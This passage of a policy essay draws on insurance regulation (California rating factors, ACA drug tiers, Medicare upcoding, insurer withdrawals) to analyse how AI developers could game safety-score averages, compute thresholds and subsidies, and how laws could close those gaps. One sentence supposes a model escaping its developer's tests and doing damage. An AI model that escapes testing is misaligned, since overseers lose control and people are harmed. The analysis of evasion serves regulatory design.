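| Course for mature drivers | Optional | 0.31 |
| Second driver's characteristics | Optional | 0.24 |

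Territory affected premiums far more than driving record did, although voters had been promised the opposite. The plan still passed because the ten optional weights add up to 98.17 and average 9.82, which is less than 10.51.

State Farm's plan would have failed without the last factor in the table, which changed the average premium by 24 cents. The other nine factors add up to 97.93, an average of 10.88. Adding any factor lighter than the current average lowers the average. The four heavy optional factors average 22.43, more than the weight of driving record, but five more factors with no effect on anybody's premium would have brought that average down to 9.97, low enough to pass.

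State Farm probably didn't add small factors to lower its average. It counted two territorial factors as one and combined gender with marital status, although it could have listed all four separately, which would probably have lowered its average further. State instructions also required the discount for mature drivers where claims data justified it. Still, a longer list helped an insurer under the formula, whether or not the insurer meant to exploit it.

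### Why the court accepted the average

Consumer groups and the cities of Los Angeles, San Francisco and Oakland sued. In 1998 a trial judge agreed with them that each optional factor had to weigh less than each mandatory one. To comply, insurers would have had to change many of their relativities. Insurers call it "pumping" when they increase a factor's weight by moving its relativities away from 1, and "tempering" when they reduce its weight by moving them towards 1.

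Suppose the base premium is $800 and the relativities for high, average and low mileage are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Of four drivers, one has high mileage, two have average and one has low. They pay $1,200, $800, $800 and $400, so the weight of mileage is (400 + 0 + 0 + 400) / 4, or 200. If the insurer tempers the outer relativities to 1.2 and 0.8, the high-mileage driver pays $960, the low-mileage driver pays $640, and the weight falls to 80.

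This example also shows why insurers objected. If the original prices matched the cost of claims, the high-mileage driver now pays $240 too little and the low-mileage driver $240 too much, though neither driver's risk has changed. Ina Becraft, a State Farm actuary, tested the trial judge's rule on 200,000 policies. Premiums would have risen for 65 percent of good drivers, and by at least 10 percent for 45 percent of them. The average premium would have fallen by 18 percent in Los Angeles County and risen by 85 percent in rural Inyo County.

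The department's 1994 study had tested a similar rule, and 97 percent of the changes it found were either small or in the direction voters wanted. The appeal court did not fully trust either result, because State Farm had made its own task harder by combining factors and the department had altered some insurers' practices in its model to make compliance easier.

In December 2000 the appeal court upheld the averaging rule. The judges found that the law required optional factors to weigh less than mandatory ones, but didn't specify whether this meant individually, on average or all together. Only the last reading would have guaranteed that driving record and mileage mattered most. According to uncontradicted evidence, it would also have raised premiums for most good drivers. It would have made some prices arbitrary too. In a sample of ten cars, some premiums rose if the insurer reduced the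 weight of the optional factors but fell if it increased the weight of the mandatory ones, although either method satisfied the rule.

The judges also found that the trial judge's rule would not achieve its purpose. If the mandatory factors weigh 10, 9 and 8, an insurer can use two territorial factors that weigh 7 each. Each complies with the rule, but together they give territory a weight of 14, more than any mandatory factor. An earlier version of the regulations had ten territorial factors, which could have weighed 70 in total.

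The underlying problem was that voters had been promised both that driving record would count for more than address and that good drivers throughout the state would pay less. Both promises could be kept only if driving record predicted claims better than address did, and the evidence indicated that it didn't. The court left the compromise to the commissioner, who had more expertise. That is a respectable legal reason for upholding the rule, but the judges conceded that the rule did not ensure prices depended mainly on driving record and mileage.

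### The 2006 correction

A later commissioner closed the gap by regulation in 2006. Under *Section 2632.8* of the California Code of Regulations, driving record must weigh most, followed by mileage, experience, and then "each individual weight of each optional factor". Adding trivial factors no longer helps an insurer comply, because each optional factor must weigh less than experience on its own.

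The amended regulation also has a new formula for weight. For each category of customer, the insurer takes the distance between its relativity and the average relativity, multiplies this by the category's share of customers and by the base rate, and adds up the results. In the mileage example this gives (0.5 × 25% × $800) + (0 × 50% × $800) + (0.5 × 25% × $800), or 200 again. An insurer that has to correct a factor uses this formula:

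new relativity = average + (old relativity − average) × correction factor

A correction factor of 0.4 turns 1.5 into 1.2 and 0.5 into 0.8, because it shrinks each value's distance from 1 to 40% of what it was. A correction factor above 1 increases a rating factor's weight, which is called pumping, and one below 1 reduces it, which is called tempering. The insurer may not leave a corrected factor's weight more than 0.25 above that of the next factor in the ranking, so it can't distort prices much more than the ranking requires.

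Insurers had until July 2008 to comply fully. *California Auto Rating Factors 2008* (2009), a presentation by the actuarial consultancy Perr&Knight, gives the weights for one large insurer, called Company A, before the change and in its plan for full compliance. The two sets use different units, so the table shows each weight as a multiple of driving record's weight.

| Factor | End of 2005 | Full compliance |
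|---|---|---|
| Annual mileage | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Driving experience | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Territory | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Gender and marital status | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| Several policies with the company | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| All optional factors added together | 4.30 | 3.43 |

The new rule worked on the factors it targeted. Territory had carried more weight than driving record, and it now carried little more than half as much. Company A also dropped its smallest factor, the second driver's characteristics. That may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect once small factors stopped helping insurers pass.

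The discount for customers with several policies gained weight, ending just below the limit set by driving experience. Together, the optional factors still weighed more than three times as much as driving record. According to Perr&Knight, insurers also complied by moving postal codes between price bands and by splitting or combining factors. The appeal court had predicted that splitting factors would be a weakness, but it does limited damage in California because insurers can use only factors on the commissioner's list, which contains two for territory.

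The insurers' objection still applies to the 2006 rule. Territory predicts claims, so a rule that halves its influence makes some careful rural drivers pay for accidents in cities. Voters may reasonably want that, but the regulator should tell them about it.

### How a safety score can mislead

An AI law could repeat the mistake of 1996 by requiring a minimum average across a set of safety tests. Suppose the pass mark is 90. A model scores 97 on each of nine tests and 30 on the tenth, which measures whether it refuses to help with biological weapons. Its average is 90.3, so it passes. Without one of the easy tests, its average would be 89.6 and it would fail. A developer that helps choose the tests therefore has a reason to suggest more easy ones.

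If the agency tests each item separately, a safe model can fail by chance. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails a safe model 2 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about a third of safe models will fail at least one. The agency can reduce these wrongful failures by allowing one retest on new questions. Averaging the scores would also reduce them, but it would let the dangerous model pass.

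Some safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is. In 2024 Richard Ren and co-authors gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on general tests, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including those on a well-known test of truthfulness. Ren and co-authors warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Some other safety scores, such as those for hazardous knowledge, got worse as models became more capable.

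Later work has made it easier to adjust for capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale for comparing models. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point on such a scale comes with 2 more points on a truthfulness test. A new model that is 5 points more capable should then score about 10 points higher on truthfulness. If it gains only 8, its safety training probably hasn't improved. The adjustment matters when a law gives credit for a safety measure. If the law aims only to make chatbots tell fewer falsehoods, the agency can use the raw score, because the public benefits whatever the cause.

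A developer can also choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and it ranked second. When the downloadable version was ranked later, it came 32nd. Researchers then found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the release. LMArena measures popularity, but the same method would work on a safety test. If a model has a one in ten chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits 20 slightly different versions has an 88 percent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9^20), as long as their results are independent.

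### What a compute threshold misses

A law also needs a measure to decide which models it covers. Several use a compute threshold, which applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 operations (roughly, additions or multiplications), and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A developer knows its planned total before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous.

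A threshold based on training computation can miss highly capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with under 10^26 operations. A duty that applied only to models above 10^26 would have missed most of that year's Claude models. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, correctly replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still catch the largest models for now.

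A compute threshold will catch fewer models as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The two-year figure is well below even the EU's threshold.

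Reasoning models also gain capability from the computation they use while answering, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, just as companies were turning to these models.

Lowering the threshold would cover more models but also more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest the gap is smaller for many of them.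 The objection about cost is fair if crossing the threshold triggers every duty, but much weaker if it triggers only a short test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would not exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data OpenAI had published but saw problems with using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149.

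Loss doesn't reflect these gains because they come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers can also change the reported loss by how they set up training or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Insurers reacted similarly in California, where Company A reduced the weight of territory and increased the weight of its multi-policy discount.

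### Triggers based on capability

The alternative is to apply the duty when a model can do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers already name such capabilities in advance, for example helping people who have basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. In one test, novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

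This measures harm much more directly than counting operations does, and it applies even to efficient models that are cheap to train. But a trial with human novices is slow and expensive, and nobody can run it until the model exists. Interpreting the result also takes judgment. If 20 percent of novices succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, somebody has to decide whether that is dangerous enough, and at present the developer usually decides. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the safety level Anthropic had given that model but thought the process behind such decisions was "breaking down".

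A general capability index is quicker, since developers run most of the tests anyway. But its units are arbitrary, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not add the same danger as a rise from 140 to 150. A model with an average score could also be unusually good at virology, so the index has the same weakness as State Farm's average.

Regulators could also look at what AI does inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures bear on risks that can arise before a model is released, but outsiders can't easily check them. When the evaluation group METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's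 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and adds that METR could freely publish its main conclusions. An agency that has to impose a legal duty needs to see the evidence itself, even if published conclusions may be enough for the public.

Using both kinds of trigger would avoid the worst problems of each. A fairly low compute threshold could require a developer to notify the agency and run a short set of capability tests. Only a model that scored well on a test for a dangerous capability would need the full trial and the safeguards that reduce performance. A small developer with a harmless model would lose a few days, and an efficient but dangerous model would be harder to miss. The compute threshold would still have to fall over time, and the agency would need the power to order tests on a model below it.

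### Drafting the measure

A compliance measure for released models might read:

*A model must meet the limit for every test in the schedule separately. Only the agency may add, remove, split or combine tests. The developer must submit the version it intends to release, with the same safeguards and settings, and must report every earlier attempt. The agency must review the tests and limits at least once a year, and the existing limits apply until it replaces them.*

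The first sentence prevents a good score on one test from cancelling a bad score on another. The second fixes the number of items, so a developer cannot spread a failure over more of them or gain a larger allowance by splitting them. If a law allowed five dangerous answers in each category, for example, a developer that divided biology into three categories would be allowed fifteen.

The third sentence has to cover safeguards because many products combine a model with separate classifiers, and the model may pass only when they are on. Settings matter because a model may be more capable when it reasons for longer. The developer should also have to retest after a substantial update. Reporting earlier attempts lets the agency see how many it took to pass.

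Before adopting the measure, the agency should test it on existing models, including some that experts already consider unsafe. California's insurance department had the records to test its averaging rule this way. If it had checked whether a plan in which territory outweighed driving record could pass, it would have seen the problem before 1996.

California's SB 53 is a partial model for the yearly review. It requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The old limits should stay in force during a review, because if they expired automatically, a developer could escape them by delaying the review.

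## Reducing the gain from evasion

A well-drafted compliance measure makes evasion harder but doesn't reduce what a firm gains by evading. American health insurers had a great deal to gain from evading the Affordable Care Act, which stopped them from turning sick people away or charging them more. Patients with expensive illnesses now paid the same premiums as healthy customers of the same age, so some insurers redesigned their plans to steer these patients to competitors.

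### Plans that sick people would avoid

Health insurers sort the drugs they cover into tiers. Patients pay little for drugs in the lowest tier and much more for those in the highest, which steers them towards a cheap drug when it works as well as an expensive one. In May 2014 a complaint to the US health department alleged that insurers in Florida had put every HIV drug, including generics, in the top tier. This would leave patients no cheaper drug to choose, so the purpose was more likely to make people with HIV pick another insurer.

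*Using Drugs to Discriminate* (Jacobs and Sommers, 2015) checked a common class of HIV drugs in 48 plans across 12 states and found the same pattern in 12 plans, five of them in states where the complaint had named no insurer. Patients' own spending on HIV drugs averaged $4,892 in those 12 plans and $1,615 in the others, according to AJMC's *Insurers Find New Way to Discriminate Against Patients*. Those 12 plans had lower premiums, and the law caps what a patient pays in a year, but Healio (2015) reports that treatment still cost someone with HIV about $3,000 a year more.

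Regulators found such plans hard to identify. Federal officials proposed looking for insurers that put unusually many restrictions on a class of drugs. Berry points out in *Discrimination, by what yardstick?* that if a few more companies had restricted HIV drugs in the same way, none of them would have looked unusual. An AI regulator that judged safeguards by what most developers do would have the same problem.

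High tiers might also simply reflect high drug prices. In *Screening in Contract Design*, Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017) found a way to separate the two explanations. They used the medical claims of 11.7 million people who had other commercial insurance in 2012 and 2013 to find what each person's care had cost. They then used the government's published payment formulas to calculate what an insurer on the Exchanges, the marketplaces created by the Act, would have received for the same person. From these figures they calculated the average profit or loss on the users of each of 220 classes of drug.

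The study then compared how 501 Exchange plans and about 3,200 employers' plans covered each class of drugs in 2015. These employers pay for their staff's care themselves and can't easily drop an employee who falls ill, so they gain little by deterring sick people. If a class of drugs is simply overpriced, both kinds of plan should restrict it.

Employers' plans restricted 43 percent of the drugs in classes with very profitable users (the 90th percentile) and 45 percent in classes with very unprofitable users (the 10th). Exchange plans restricted 53 percent and 76 percent, respectively. For the most unprofitable 5 percent of classes, Exchange plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to put a drug in a high tier, require prior approval or exclude it from coverage, after adjusting for how employers' plans treated the same drug.

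The insurers were responding to the profitability of the patient more than the price of the drug. Drugs in the class that identified a patient made up only 6 percent of that patient's medical costs on average, and plans restricted even cheap generics if the people who took them were unprofitable. Pfizer paid for part of this research, and a drug company would welcome evidence that insurers' incentives are partly to blame for patients' bills. But no funder had the right to review the paper beforehand, and the comparison with employers is hard to dismiss.

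### How risk adjustment works

The Act's designers had expected insurers to avoid sick people, and they tried to remove the incentive through risk adjustment, a system of payments between insurers that compensates those with costlier customers. In this example, a healthy customer costs $2,000 a year and one with a chronic illness costs $12,000. Two insurers have 100 customers each and charge everyone $4,000, the average cost across both.

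| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy customers | 90 | 70 |
| Ill customers | 10 | 30 |
| Premiums | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Claims | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Profit before risk adjustment | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Risk adjustment | −$100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit after risk adjustment | 0 | 0 |

Each insurer pays in $2,000 for every healthy customer, which is the average cost minus that customer's expected cost, and receives $8,000 for every ill one. Insurer A pays in $180,000 and receives $80,000, a net payment of $100,000. An ill customer now brings in $12,000, exactly what the care costs, so neither company gains by driving ill customers away.

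On the Exchanges this worked for most patients. Someone who took a certain type of heart drug cost the insurer $24,129 a year and paid a premium of about $4,200. Risk adjustment added $17,878, and reinsurance, a temporary scheme that in 2015 paid half of a customer's claims between $45,000 and $250,000, added $3,680. The insurer received $25,758 in all and made a small profit. Most of the 220 drug classes were similarly close to break-even.

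A minority of patients still cost the insurer more than they brought in. Users of a class of drugs that includes a common treatment for multiple sclerosis cost $61,000 each and brought in $47,000, a loss of $14,000. Without the two schemes, the loss would have been nearly $57,000, so the schemes removed about three-quarters of it. Women in fertility treatment were also unprofitable, because the formula left infertility out. The drugs that Exchange plans restricted most were the kinds these patients used.

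The HIV evidence fits this pattern less well. Geruso and colleagues found that insurers had no strong reason to avoid users of antiviral drugs as a whole, but they note that the class is broad and most of its users do not have HIV.

### How insurers adapted to the formula

Risk adjustment has a longer history in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use Medicare, the government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. The government pays the insurer directly for each member. Until 2004 the payment depended almost entirely on factors such as age, sex and county. Since then it has also depended on a risk score calculated from the member's recorded illnesses.

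A formula like this pays the average cost of an illness, and some patients cost much less than the average. In the example above, half of the ill customers might have a mild form that costs $8,000 and half a severe form that costs $16,000, while the formula uses only the diagnosis. Before risk adjustment, the insurer lost $4,000 on a mild case and made $2,000 on a healthy customer. Afterwards it makes $4,000 on the mild case and nothing on the healthy customer. If the insurer can identify the mild cases, it now has more to gain from choosing its customers than before.

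*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, by Brown, Duggan and colleagues, used Medicare survey data to show that people who joined private plans after 2004 had higher risk scores than earlier joiners, relative to those who stayed in ordinary Medicare, so the insurers had stopped avoiding people with recorded illnesses. But the new members cost less than others with the same score. The new risk-adjustment formula explained 11 percent of the variation in people's costs, up from about 1 percent, while insurers could probably predict at least 20 percent. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency when it was preparing the change, later said a $50,000 patient was appealing because "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

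Brown and colleagues estimate that overpayments rose by about 9 percent of average Medicare spending per person, although in their summary they say only that they found no evidence of a net fall. This result is much less encouraging than the one from the Exchanges, but the two studies measured different things. Geruso and colleagues calculated the profit on the average user of each drug. Even if a formula is right about the average patient, an insurer can still recruit patients who cost less than average.

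Insurers can also change the score itself. If Insurer A finds a reason to record the chronic illness for a healthy customer, its revenue rises by $10,000 and its costs stay the same. Real cases are usually less blatant. A doctor paid by ordinary Medicare might write "diabetes" where a private plan records "diabetes with complications", and the plan may well be right. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) describes a paper in which Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated that this practice raised risk scores by 6 to 16 percent, depending on the plan, with the largest increases where doctors owned the insurer. Geruso advised regulators to give less weight in the formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

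MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend $76 billion, or 14 percent, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than if they were in ordinary Medicare. It attributes $57 billion to members who cost less than their scores predict and $22 billion to extra diagnoses, while other differences save about $3 billion. Insurers dispute this. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for a group that lobbies for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by officials at the Medicare agency that puts the difference due to extra diagnoses at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The commission projects about 4 percent after the agency's standard correction.

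That correction cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9 percent, the legal minimum. The agency could cut more but never has. A uniform cut is also unfair to insurers that don't inflate their scores. In 2024, about 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight companies recorded scores more than 20 percent above those in ordinary Medicare. A revised formula has worked better. MedPAC estimated the total excess at 20 percent a year earlier, and it attributes most of the fall to the new formula and to newer data showing slower growth in scores.

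The government is also becoming stricter about which diagnoses count. CMS will ignore diagnoses from audio-only appointments, and diagnoses that an insurer finds by searching medical records without linking them to a visit, except for members who have just changed insurer, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). It expects this change to lower payments by 1.53 percent in 2027, but growth in coding to raise scores by 2.50 percent. CMS postponed a formula based on newer data to give insurers more time. In November it proposed changes to its audits that it thinks could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

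### Making compliance cheaper for AI developers

Like an insurer, an AI developer can redesign its product to avoid a rule. If a law required an expensive monitor on every AI agent, a developer could sell its model as a plain chatbot and let another company sell the software that turns it into an agent. Legislators could try to ban each such move. They could also copy the Exchanges, where the law required plans to cover certain drugs and risk adjustment reduced insurers' losses on the people who needed those drugs.

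Consider a safeguard that would cost a developer $40 million a year in lost profit. The government offers a benefit worth $25 million to developers that adopt it, so an honest developer is only $15 million worse off. A dishonest one may claim the benefit as well. If *p* is the chance that the government detects the evasion and withholds the benefit, then, leaving fines aside:

gain from evasion = $40 million − (*p* × $25 million)

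The gain from evasion falls to $15 million if detection is certain, and to $27.5 million if the chance of detection is 50%. If nobody checks, the gain stays at $40 million and the public has spent $25 million for nothing. A benefit therefore can't replace testing. The benefit also gives developers something new to misreport, as risk adjustment did for insurers.

### Cheaper computing for safer developers

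Computing power is one of a developer's largest costs, so a government could offer it at a discount. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a theoretical model by Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager that shows how such a discount might go wrong. As in Trager's earlier model, developers divide their spending between performance and safety.

When developers are all alike, cheaper computing makes them safer only if increasing the computing used for performance and safety by the same proportion raises safety faster than performance. Take a developer that uses 90 units of computing for performance and 10 for safety. At half the price, it can afford 180 and 20. The risk falls if the more powerful model needs 15 units to be as safe as the old one, but rises if it needs 30, even though the developer has doubled the computing it uses for safety. Nobody has a good measurement of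 which case applies to current models.

Giving the discount to one developer can also backfire, because a small lead may provoke rivals to neglect safety to catch up. In the model, a subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead makes it as safe as anyone could want, because it no longer has to hurry. But such a subsidy pays for a near-monopoly, which has obvious drawbacks that the summary doesn't discuss. Modest subsidies generally do more good for the leader than for a developer that is behind, though this depends on the assumptions.

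Subsidising the more cautious developer may lead its rival to take more risk, whereas the cautious developer would not take more risk if the rival were subsidised. The cautious developer is still usually the better one to subsidise if the rival sees almost no danger. When their views of the danger are closer, it is unclear which to subsidise. The summary concludes that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is probably much better than a general change in price.

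The discount should then depend on the audit result, not on how much computing the developer says it spends on safety. Much of a developer's work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model on human preferences, for example, makes it safer and more popular with customers. If the discount grew with reported safety spending, a developer would have an incentive to report all of this training as safety work. As with the diabetes diagnosis, the label might be defensible. A developer could also pass the audit with one version of a model and use the discounted computing to train another.

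### Preference in public purchasing

Governments buy a lot of software, and they can favour suppliers whose models have a particular safeguard without much new law. In July 2025, an American executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, so a government can use its contracts to influence how models behave. The risk is that the next government may want something quite different from its suppliers.

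A simple method is for the government to give bids extra points for verified safeguards. If one model scores 85 for quality and price, and a safer one scores 78, a 10-point bonus for a verified safeguard would win the safer model the contract. The size of the bonus makes public how much performance the government is willing to give up. Agencies with urgent work, particularly in defence, may resent this and ask for exemptions.

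A purchasing preference is worth no more to a developer than its government contracts. A developer that earns $20 million from government work will not accept a $40 million loss across its whole business to keep it. It will make a safe version for officials and sell the ordinary one to everybody else. The government's own offices would be safer, but the mandate would be no easier to enforce elsewhere. The preference could instead depend on safeguards in all of a company's comparable products.

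A developer might misreport which products are comparable, or describe a safeguard as standard when most customers can switch it off. A buyer should test both the version it receives and the one on general sale, and repeat the tests after the contract starts.

### Liability protection for certified developers

A government short of money could offer legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a public commission license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer under tort law (the law on compensation for injury and damage) for harm that its customers cause by misusing a model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers.

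Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would likewise be unreasonable to hold an AI developer liable for every misuse of a general-purpose technology. Courts are also slow and erratic, and about half the money awarded in American tort cases goes to legal fees and other costs.

Developers could flock to the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that certifier covers loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation. But the threat may be hard to believe. If one certifier covered most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well look for an excuse not to do it.

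The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for nearly the opposite policy. He wants developers to be strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, with punitive damages when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe too large to insure. This would give developers a financial reason to keep looking for safeguards that no official has thought of, whereas a certified developer under Ball's scheme would have little such reason to look for safeguards against misuse beyond those its certifier requires.

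Ball's scheme sacrifices less deterrence where the possible damage far exceeds what a developer could pay, because liability is a weak incentive there anyway. Victims would still be worse off if they could sue only an untraceable criminal. Ball mentions that a legislature could limit the protection to smaller harms, for example below $500 million, or only presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. The second version seems better for the public, though Ball warns that some developers might then decline to join. A legislature could also combine full protection with a compensation fund. Ball cites an estimate that the American fund for vaccine injuries pays about 85 percent of its money to victims.

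The scheme would reward developers for blaming their users, because it protects them when a customer misuses a model but not when a model escapes from the developer's own tests and does damage. After an accident with an AI agent, the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Certifiers should require tamper-proof records of what the agent did and what the user asked for, stored where the developer can't edit them.

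### Publicly funded research

Public money can also lower the alignment tax itself. If research reduced the cost of the safeguard in the earlier example from $40 million to $10 million, no developer could gain more than $10 million by leaving it out, even if the government never caught anyone. The other three benefits reduce the gain only when somebody checks whether developers are using the safeguard.

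Developers do some of this research already, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But a company has less reason to pay for methods that mainly help its competitors, or to publish those that give it an advantage. Governments have begun to fund such research on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. A year or two before a mandate takes effect, the regulator could direct such money to the safeguards it expects to require. Trager's earlier work suggests that developers may spend the savings on more powerful models, so the safety target would have to rise with them.

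A developer applying for a grant could present ordinary product work as safety research. It might later report that the publicly funded method fails on its own models, to win an exemption or another grant. Such a report could be true, since methods that work on one model or set of training examples often do much less on another. The agency could pay part of the grant as a prize, only after outsiders have used the method on a model the developer did not choose and reached the safety target with no more than the promised loss of performance. A developer that asks for an exemption should have to let the agency test the method on its model.

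## When firms leave: insurance markets and AI development

A firm that can't afford to obey a rule and can't evade it may still be able to leave. An insurer can stop selling in a state, and an AI developer can withhold a model from a country, train it elsewhere or use it only internally. Insurers often threaten to leave when a regulator proposes a ban, and sometimes they do. Their record gives some idea of when a regulator should believe such threats.

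### The District of Columbia's ban on HIV tests

In August 1986 a District of Columbia law stopped health, life and disability insurers from using HIV tests. Insurers could not refuse or cancel cover because somebody had tested positive or had declined a test. For five years they also could not use test results to set premiums, and after that they would need official permission. They could still exclude people who already had an AIDS diagnosis. Brunetta (1988), in *HIV and DC*, notes that no other American jurisdiction outlawed every kind of AIDS testing by insurers.

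The industry sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. According to the ruling, *Am. Council of Life Ins. v. District of Columbia* (1986), insurers argued that a person who tested positive was 26 times as likely to die early, and that three tests in sequence were 99.9 percent reliable. The judge found this persuasive and thought the council should reconsider, but upheld the law. The council had not had all of this evidence when it voted, so the judge could not call the law irrational.

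Many insurers then stopped selling new individual policies in the District. AIDS accounted for only about 1 percent of life insurance claims in 1986, according to Institutional Investor's *Bungling the AIDS Crisis* (1987), but insurers were worried about future claims. People who had tested positive had a strong reason to buy life insurance. A life insurer usually fixes the price of an individual policy for years, so it can't raise premiums if claims are higher than expected, whereas a health insurer can raise them every year. Suppose a $200,000 life policy costs $400 a year, or $4,000 over ten years. If one new customer in fifty died of AIDS in that time, the insurer would pay an extra $4,000 per policy on average, as much as it collected in premiums.

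The D.C. Council's code also bars insurers from using marital status, neighbourhood, occupation or similar factors to predict AIDS. Insurers elsewhere had tried this, and some avoided hairdressers and florists. Without the test or these proxies, an insurer in the District could only charge everybody more or leave. The District had less than 0.3 percent of the country's population, so a national company lost very little by leaving.

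The council gave way in December 1988, dropping its ban on testing but keeping much of the protection against misuse of the results. D.C. Council's *Prohibition of Discrimination in the Provision of Insurance Amendment Act of 1988* (1989) required insurers to get applicants' signed consent and use a procedure that the public health commissioner had certified as the most accurate. Applicants could appeal a positive result. Anyone who improperly disclosed a result faced a fine of up to $5,000. Insurers could not ask about sexual orientation or use a person's job or living arrangements to decide whom to test.

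The council faced pressure from Congress, which can override the District's laws, as well as from insurers' withdrawals. Institutional Investor reported in December 1987 that the Senate had overturned the ban. The ban survived, since the council was still amending it a year later, but the Senate's opposition gave the council another reason to retreat. It isn't clear how much the withdrawals would have achieved alone.

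### Health insurance in Kentucky, Washington and New York

In the 1990s several states required health insurers to accept all applicants and largely ignore their health when setting premiums (community rating). Kentucky's law took effect in 1995. More than 40 insurers stopped selling individual policies there, leaving one large private company and a state-run plan. The legislature had undone most of the reform by 1998.

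Washington State's 1993 reform was supposed to require everyone to have health insurance. The legislature repealed that requirement in 1995 but kept the rules on insurers, so healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy cover. The state's insurance commissioner also resisted large premium increases. By late 1999 it was almost impossible to buy a new individual policy in the state. Insurers returned after a 2000 law let them send the costliest applicants, about 8 percent of the total, to a separate high-risk pool.

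From 1993, New York's insurers had to charge people of all ages the same price in both the individual and small-employer markets. In 2002 the economists Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo tested whether this had caused a death spiral by comparing New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such law, and Connecticut, which had a milder one. They also compared workers at small firms, which the law affected, with workers at large firms, which it didn't. Fewer people at small firms had insurance after the reform, but the decline was no worse in New York than in the other two states. The main change was that New Yorkers moved into health maintenance organisations, which limit the choice of doctors.

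This is good evidence that community rating doesn't always destroy a market, but it is mostly evidence about employers. When an employer pays most of the premium, healthy workers have little reason to drop out, which keeps the average cost down. But by the late 2000s, New York's market for people who bought their own insurance had shrunk to some tens of thousands of customers in a state of 19 million, and its premiums were among the highest in the country.

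### Car insurers that arrived

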